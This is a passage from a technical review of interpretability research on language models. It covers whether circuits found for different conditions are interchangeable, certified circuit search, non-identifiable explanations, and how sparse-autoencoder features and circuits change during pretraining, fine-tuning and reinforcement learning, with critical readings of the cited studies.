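They also checked that their method can detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

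The average accuracies don't show an asymmetry between rare and common words. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rare ones. Circuits for rare words are somewhat larger and contain most of the edges in circuits for common words. A circuit found on easy prompts can therefore be incomplete on harder ones. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so rare words don't always give the more general circuit.

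The paper's main result is that "band-specific" edges help other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In every model, adding these edges to the core, the set of edges found in all five conditions, matches the full circuit's accuracy. But the paper also finds that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing, so the added set most likely included every edge outside the core. If so, the main result mostly confirms that whole circuits transfer, which the accuracies already show.

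Keeping only the edges shared by every circuit is also a poor way to find the mechanism. In the 1.4B model, this core recovers just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovers nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. Backup routes would explain this, since the search may keep a different route each time.

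The score also depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Many studies leave all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the circuit contains at least one of them. For the strict core in the 1.4B model, this raises accuracy by 85 percentage points. If a description lists only the selected edges, its score then depends partly on edges it omits.

The evidence supports the paper's title well for copying, where the rule is the same for every band. Circuits also transferred well on subject-verb agreement, but the researchers ran fewer tests there. They don't rule out differences at particular token positions or between features inside a component. They also cite Franco and colleagues, who found that IOI circuits for individual prompts fall into families and that the same attention head can carry different signals in different sentence templates. Changing the sentence structure may therefore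 matter more than changing the words.

### Stability and generalisation

If a model uses a different procedure for each kind of prompt, it may fail on kinds it hasn't learned. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this idea into a measure. Instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit, Sun gives each edge e a score c(e), the average change in performance when it is ablated. The task is then split into subtasks, and the rank correlation ρ shows how similarly two subtasks order the edges. A model is *ε-stable* if

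average ρ(c for one subtask, c for another) > ε

for every way of splitting the task that the researcher considers. Common subtasks count more than rare ones.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2B on addition, with one subtask for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. At a threshold of ρ = 0.6, the 64 subtasks formed about five families. For example, sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number were in different families. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks formed one family, so the number of circuits depends on the threshold chosen.

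The link with generalisation is less clear for phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, but it changed the model's circuit scores and lowered its accuracy by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuit scores differed for these too, but accuracy was much more stable. Sun argues that different circuits are desirable in the second case. The measure can therefore be used to assess generalisation only if someone already knows whether two subtasks need the same computation. Even then, a good general procedure might handle both subtasks with the same circuit.

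In a third experiment, which split questions about sport at random, scores were more similar when the models reasoned step by step. Because the split was random, the greater similarity may partly reflect less noise between samples.

The rank correlation also gives equal weight to all of Gemma's roughly 79,000 edges, so noise in the order of the unimportant ones can lower it. Sun didn't test whether a circuit for one subtask could do another. That matters because, as the copying experiment shows, different edges can carry out the same procedure. Sun notes that duplicate mechanisms make a model's description longer, but a low correlation doesn't show that the model has any.

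### A guarantee against small changes

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the circuit search more stable. The method deletes each example with some probability, runs an ordinary circuit search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if it appears in, for example, more than 95% of runs, and as outside the circuit if it appears in fewer than 5%. It abstains on all other components and leaves them out of the circuit.

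The guarantee follows from the random deletions. If someone changes r examples and the deletion probability is p, a run deletes all the changed examples with probability at least pʳ. In that case the change makes no difference, so it can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. For a vote threshold τ, the majority therefore stays the same as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one change can lower the share from 95% to 55% at worst, but two changes could lower it to 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one added, removed or replaced example. The paper reports guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger data sets. At the same threshold, a guarantee for 59 changes requires a deletion probability of about 99%, so each search uses only about 1% of the examples.

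The paper's theorem goes further and states that the certified circuit itself doesn't change, but this doesn't follow from the paper's own definitions. Suppose a search always selects a component unless one odd example is present. The component gets 100% of the votes without that example but only 60% with it, so adding the example would make the method abstain and drop the component. The calculation guarantees only that most runs still include it.

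Certified circuits can be smaller than those found by ordinary search. On GPT-2's IOI task, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. On Greater-Than it needed 1% instead of 4%. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long because the runs can share most of their calculations. The main drawback is that a component that matters only for an unusual kind of prompt may not get enough votes to be included.

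The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording every prompt, which would usually take far more changes than the permitted number, and it doesn't show that the circuit behaves like the model. A faithful circuit should reproduce most of the model's mistakes, but on a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits for individual classes reached 94% accuracy while the full image classifier got 7%. The test for each circuit used only images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

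### Several explanations of one small network

More data can reduce sampling noise, but several explanations may meet the same standard even with unlimited data. The explanation is then *non-identifiable*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These produce the same output through different intermediate steps.

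The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's output on every input, and found many. They then tried to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading was valid if converting the neurons' values to true or false and then applying the gate gave the same result as running the network first and converting its values afterwards. Individual circuits had several valid readings.

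For example, suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron is an "or" gate if values above 0.5 count as true, and an "and" gate if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the circuit can rule out some interpretations, but several remained in the trained network.

The problem remained when the researchers started from a proposed algorithm. They tested two algorithms for XOR by changing an intermediate value in each one and making the matching change in the network. Both algorithms predicted the outcome perfectly, and each fitted the network in several places.

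XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs. Its whole behaviour can be described in four bits, fewer than it takes to describe almost any circuit, so there is little evidence for choosing between candidate circuits. Larger tasks provide more evidence, but larger networks also contain more candidates. The copying experiment shows that different sets of edges can work equally well in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but its evidence points to a single copying mechanism rather than to incompatible algorithms.

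Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts what the network does or lets people control it. That is reasonable for prompts on which the explanations agree. But they may predict different behaviour on new prompts, and a researcher who has found only one explanation won't know that the others disagree with it.

### When a simplified model goes wrong

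Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified descriptions of a model still match it on new kinds of input. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar values. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised, and sometimes it generalised better than the original, which also makes it a poor description because it hides the original's weakness.

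One reason is that a simplification can discard a small signal that matters only on some inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest principal components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. High explained variance can hide this problem, because the hard feature may account for very little of the variance.

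Circuits have the same weakness. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that found the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

### One description or several

A task needs a second circuit only if the first one fails on some of the task's prompts. By that standard, copying in Pythia-1.4B needs only one circuit (K = 1 in the two-part code), even though the search finds a different one every time.

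The choice of circuit still matters. Naming a circuit's edges takes about 13,600 bits for the most common words and 16,500 for the rarest of the four bands. The circuit for the rarest band is worth the extra 2,900 bits because it also works well on common words. Keeping a separate circuit for each of the five conditions would take about 74,000 bits and add little.

A full description of the transformers trained to copy or recall needs both circuits and the rule that the first token determines which one is used. Gemma may likewise use several procedures for addition, depending on the lengths of the numbers, or it may use one procedure that works better on some lengths than on others. Running each family's circuit on the other families' sums would help distinguish these possibilities.

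## Features and circuits when the model is trained further

After a model is trained further, its old sparse autoencoder (SAE) may still work, need a short retraining or become unusable. Ordinary fine-tuning of the image model CLIP raised the fraction of variance its old SAE left unexplained (FVU) above 1, while reinforcement learning on maths problems appreciably changed only about ten features of a small language model. In one model, retraining an old SAE restored its reconstructions but left individual features less informative than before.

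### Three ways to compare two versions

A model changes most during pretraining, when it is first trained on general text. Developers then usually *fine-tune* it on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, or use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers. These later stages also change the weights, so a dictionary fitted to the earlier activations may no longer fit.

The simplest way to test whether features survive further training is to apply the old dictionary to the new model and measure the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the number of active features (L0) and which features are active. This test can't identify a concept that the old dictionary has no feature for, because the concept appears only as extra error or as an odd mixture of old features. The test can also exaggerate the change. If training rotated every activation in a layer and adjusted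 the later layers to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but the old dictionary would no longer reconstruct that layer's activations well.

Another option is to train a new SAE on the new model and match the two dictionaries. However, changing the seed alone changes many features. In Paulo and Belrose's test on Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained with different seeds had only 30% of their features in common. If 25% of features match between an old and a new version of a model, the update may have caused very little of the mismatch. A fair comparison also needs the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same version with different seeds.

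Researchers can also fit one dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, to both the original model and the further-trained one. Each feature has a single strength per token but a separate direction for each model, so features don't need to be matched between models. However, features common to both models explain most of the activations, so a crosscoder can fail to capture a small but important change.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares these approaches on Pythia-160M's unembedding, the table that turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. An SAE fitted to the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) failed on early ones. Separate SAEs for each of 32 checkpoints reconstructed them all but needed far more active features. Dictionaries spanning all the checkpoints used few active features and kept the same feature numbering throughout, but needed extra encoder and decoder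 weights for individual checkpoints.

A crosscoder for two models has two directions per feature, which take as many bits as two ordinary dictionaries of the same width, so sharing a dictionary doesn't necessarily shorten the codebook. Sharing saves bits in the messages, because one list of active features describes both models' activations on a token. The crosscoder also needs only one set of labels.

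### Births and deaths during pretraining

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained separate TopK SAEs on four layers at seven checkpoints, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000. They paired features from consecutive checkpoints one to one if their activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a newly active feature with no earlier match as a birth, and one that disappeared without a later match as a death.

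Births became much rarer as training went on. Stecher and colleagues weight each birth by the number of tokens on which the new feature is active. In Pythia-160M, the weighted total was 1.29 million in the first 1,000 steps, 154,000 in the next 9,000 and 91,000 in the last 133,000. The rate per step exaggerates the decline, because comparing two checkpoints can reveal only one round of replacements, however many steps separate them. But the weighted total per comparison also fell, from 1.29 million in the first stage to about 23,000 in the last.

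Some of the feature births and deaths probably come from the SAEs rather than from changes in the model. Each SAE was trained on at most 256,000 activations, whereas Ghosh and colleagues found that features were still far from settled after 5 million tokens. A feature's survival is better evidence than its death, because noise in the SAEs can easily break a chain of matches but is unlikely to create one that lasts through six separately trained SAEs.

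Features that respond to many different tokens survived most often. When the features present at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M were ranked by how widely their activity was spread, 43% of the top quarter lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. The study counts only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens. The average stable feature in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs was active on 0.44%, so this cutoff would leave out many ordinary features.

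### The features that last

Stecher and colleagues call a feature a *carrier* if it persists through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 carriers, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000. The researchers conclude that this group is largely settled within the first 1% of training.

Part of that result follows from the definition, because a feature has to appear by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. The paper also reports that requiring all six leaves 37 carriers, all of which existed at step 1,000, but that is true of any feature present at every checkpoint. The count of 37 is also hard to reconcile with the survival rates. If 43% of the quarter of features with the widest activity survived, about 340 features survived from that quarter alone, so the 37 must have met some further condition.

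Removing all 51 carriers at once raised the loss by 0.90 nats per token. Removing 49 features of similar breadth that had persisted for less time raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14.

The carriers with the largest effect are also the hardest to interpret. In Pythia-160M, removing all 32 carriers with reasonably confident labels, many of which respond to word endings or connectives, had almost no effect (0.001 nats). The other 19, which respond to inputs such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese text, accounted for essentially all of the effect. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a small set of interpretable, important concepts lasts through training.

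A carrier's pattern of activity settled long before its decoder direction did. By step 1,000, most carriers were active on much the same tokens as in the finished model, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the finished model's SAE raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers did. A label such as "active on sentence openings" may therefore stay correct during further training while the direction recorded with it becomes useless. Matching features only by direction would miss that they are still active on similar tokens.

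Early activity is a weak guide to which individual features will last. Given one future carrier and one other feature at step 1,000, a simple classifier ranks the carrier higher about 80% of the time. But carriers are rare, and only 4 of the classifier's top 37 picks were carriers.

In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss on new text kept improving. The activations had collapsed into far fewer directions. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training. Training the SAE on ten times as much data left 38 active features instead of 37, so a lack of SAE training data doesn't explain the collapse.

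### The same algorithm in different heads

Circuits can also keep their function while their parts change. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The attention heads that performed a given function sometimes changed, and the size of a circuit could fluctuate considerably, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

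A description of the jobs heads do, such as "one head finds the repeated name and another copies the remaining one", stays accurate for longer during further training than a list of the heads. Updating the list takes few bits, but finding out which heads now do each job requires repeating the search.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after fine-tuning, keeping the highest-scoring 5% of edges in each. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little.

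This rule keeps the same share of edges before and after fine-tuning, so an edge can drop out just because another edge's score rose. The search is also noisy, since Bayat Makou and colleagues' repeated searches found circuits that had different edges but were functionally interchangeable. A count of changed edges therefore can't show that fine-tuning created a new mechanism. Running the old circuit inside the fine-tuned model, with everything else ablated, would be a more direct test.

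### Similar activations, different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied old dictionaries to Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the fourth, calling software tools, had 50. Chopra compared the model before and after on the same texts, using both the raw activations and the strengths of 262,144 SAE features. These are the average cosine similarities at an early layer (7) and a late one (22):

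| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning. However, the high similarity between activations and the large change in SAE features may be less contradictory than they look. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length lies in a component that is the same for every token and that fine-tuning doesn't change. If the remaining 10% has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with its old value, the overall similarity is still 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. An SAE can put the constant component in its bias, so its features mainly represent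 the part that changed.

Similarity between features may also be low because the model now represents a text differently and the SAE records this correctly, rather than because the SAE has failed. The FVU would help to tell these cases apart, but the study measures similarity instead.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes early layers most. This is based on a count of 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. But the method selects the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts only reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table instead show that safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7.

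### When the old dictionary fails

For CLIP, the FVU shows clearly that the old dictionary failed. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on the original model's image vectors and applied it to several fine-tuned versions. "Feature overlap" is the share of the original model's active features that the SAE still finds:

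| Version of CLIP | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Weights averaged with the original's | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed vectors | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructed the model's vectors less accurately than always predicting the average vector would, and about 80% of the features no longer matched. A simple rotation of the vectors doesn't explain this, because a similarity measure that rotation and uniform rescaling leave unchanged also fell, from 1.00 to 0.40. Fine-tuning had changed which images the model represents as similar.

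The last row shows that FVU alone can understate how much an update changed the features. With a penalty on the squared change in each vector, the old dictionary reconstructed the new vectors almost as well as the original ones, yet a third of the features differed.

Morelli and colleagues therefore use the SAE to control fine-tuning. If Δr is the change in an image's vector, Δs the change in its feature strengths and W_d the table of feature directions, one penalty is

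‖Δr − W_d Δs‖².

One penalty is small when the old features can account for the change from further training. A second penalty discourages features that were inactive on that image in the original model. For example, the model can learn to recognise a fire engine by strengthening "ladder" and weakening "red paint", but adding an unrelated feature incurs the second penalty. The method reportedly matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and on related tests with unfamiliar kinds of image. Developers can thus keep a dictionary of features valid by training the model to fit it, but they need to have the dictionary before the update.

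### Changes in a few features

Other studies find much more limited change. Kissane and colleagues (2024) reported that SAEs usually transfer from a base language model to its chat version. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematical examples and found that 100 SAE features accounted for 25% of the total change. That is a large share for so few of the dictionary's many thousands of features, but most of the change lay outside them.

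Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced the model's mathematical accuracy, whereas zeroing random features had little effect. This shows that the changed features matter for mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they contain what the model learned, because random features are often inactive on mathematical text, and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect.

Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict which features fine-tuning would change. They put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and looked for the features whose activity changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in fine-tuning. An interpreter could use such a list to decide which labels to check first.

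Reinforcement learning produced the most concentrated changes. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on mathematical problems. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from the original model and its later checkpoints, then measured each feature's average activity at 13 checkpoints. About ten features changed substantially, and late layers changed more than early ones.

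The features that grew stronger mostly concern layout, such as breaks between steps and markers around formulas. Adding these features' directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less. Naming ten features takes only about 140 bits if the receiver has the dictionary, so they give a short description of the training's main effect.

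After 2,000 further steps of reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning. A feature's average activity can stay the same even when the feature changes, for example if it becomes active on some geometry problems and stops being active on an equal number of algebra problems.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven reinforcement learning algorithms each left most of the weights practically unchanged. Many features could still change, because one weight can affect activations on every token. The result also doesn't guarantee that most parameter subcomponents survive, because each spans a whole matrix and scattered weight changes could affect all of them.

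### Crosscoders and false differences

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting models and data for both. For each feature of a crosscoder, they calculated

‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖),

where d_old and d_new are its directions in the two models. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and 1 means that only the new model does. Most features were near 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

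However, this ratio can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways in which a crosscoder can wrongly assign a feature to one model. The first, *complete shrinkage*, comes from the penalty that keeps the strengths and directions small. Suppose a feature with strength 1 should contribute 1.0 to the new model's activation and 0.2 to the old one's. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of length, the best value of each direction's length d minimises

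(contribution − d)² + 0.5 · d.

The solution is the contribution minus 0.25, or zero if that would be negative. The new model's direction therefore has length 0.75 and the old model's has length 0. The ratio is 1, so the feature appears entirely new, although the old model already used it at a fifth of the new model's strength.

In the second problem, *latent decoupling*, both models represent a concept, but the crosscoder reconstructs it with different features in each. Most of the apparently chat-only features in that paper's ordinary crosscoder had one of these problems. A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids the shrinkage because it limits the number of active features without penalising their strength.

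Shi and colleagues used a penalty that causes shrinkage. Their finding that most features are shared is fairly safe, since these errors create false differences. Their count of features specific to supervised fine-tuning is less certain, because it may include features that only grew much stronger.

Crosscoders also miss real differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests them on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features found a relevant feature in five of the ten, and one with 400 found one in four. The paper's own version, which reserves some features for differences between the two models being compared, found one in all ten. A crosscoder can therefore fit both models well and still miss a small change between them.

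### Five generations of synthetic text

A model may go through many updates, so small changes can accumulate. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B on their own output for five generations, with each generation producing the training text for the next. In a parallel series, they trained the models on the same amount of new human-written text, which separates the effect of synthetic text from the effect of longer training.

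The models trained on their own output became worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, Pythia needed 1.09 more bits per token than the version trained on real text, and Gemma needed 0.55 more. The original SAEs also fitted the synthetic series less well with each generation. For Pythia, the gap in error and L0 grew for three kinds of SAE and every dictionary size, most of all for the widest. In Gemma, a late layer changed a lot, while an early one changed little.

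Training the original SAEs further on each new generation removed most of the difference in reconstruction error, so the new activations were still compressible. To explain why a frozen dictionary gets worse, Gupte and colleagues analyse a simpler autoencoder that can keep only the k directions with the most variance. Suppose there are two dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps one direction. It misses 1 of the 10 units of variance. If training turns the main direction by 30 degrees, the frozen autoencoder misses

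1 + (9 − 1) · sin² 30° = 3

units, or 30% instead of 10%. Refitting the direction brings the error back to 10%.

The features did not recover as fully. The researchers tried to predict properties of a text from the one, two or five most informative features. In Pythia, these predictions remained worse than in the control series even after they retrained the SAE, especially with a single feature. Predictions from all the features showed little or no loss, so the information was still there but spread over more features.

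Gupte and colleagues explain this by a change of basis, as in the earlier example with four perpendicular features. A classifier that reads all the features can undo such a change, while one that reads a single feature can't. The argument shows only that this explanation is possible.

Gemma gave a better result than Pythia, as retraining repaired most of the loss in predictions made from a few features. Each model had only one series of each kind, so it is unclear how far this difference would hold up in repeated runs. The researchers also adapted the old SAEs instead of training new ones, and a new SAE might have found more informative features for Pythia.

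### What an update costs

The old dictionary's reconstructions remained almost as accurate after the CLIP fine-tuning with a penalty on changed vectors, and in Gemma's early layer across five generations of synthetic text. Anyone who uses the feature labels still has to check them, because a third of CLIP's active features changed even with the penalty.

If the reconstruction has become worse, a short retraining may be enough. If the variance left unexplained by Bloom's GPT-2 SAE had doubled from 7% to 14%, a completely new dictionary that restored the old error would save more bits than it takes to describe after about 400,000 tokens. Crosscoders need more preparation. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 100 million pairs of activations to compare two models.

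Further training creates the most work for interpreters when features no longer mean what their labels say. Description length is a poor measure of this work. New labels of 80 bits each for 25,000 features add only 2 million bits, about 1% of the dictionary's length, but a person who spent one minute checking each feature would need more than 400 hours. If only ten features have changed, as in the short reinforcement learning run, checking them takes ten minutes, provided the interpreter knows which ten they are.
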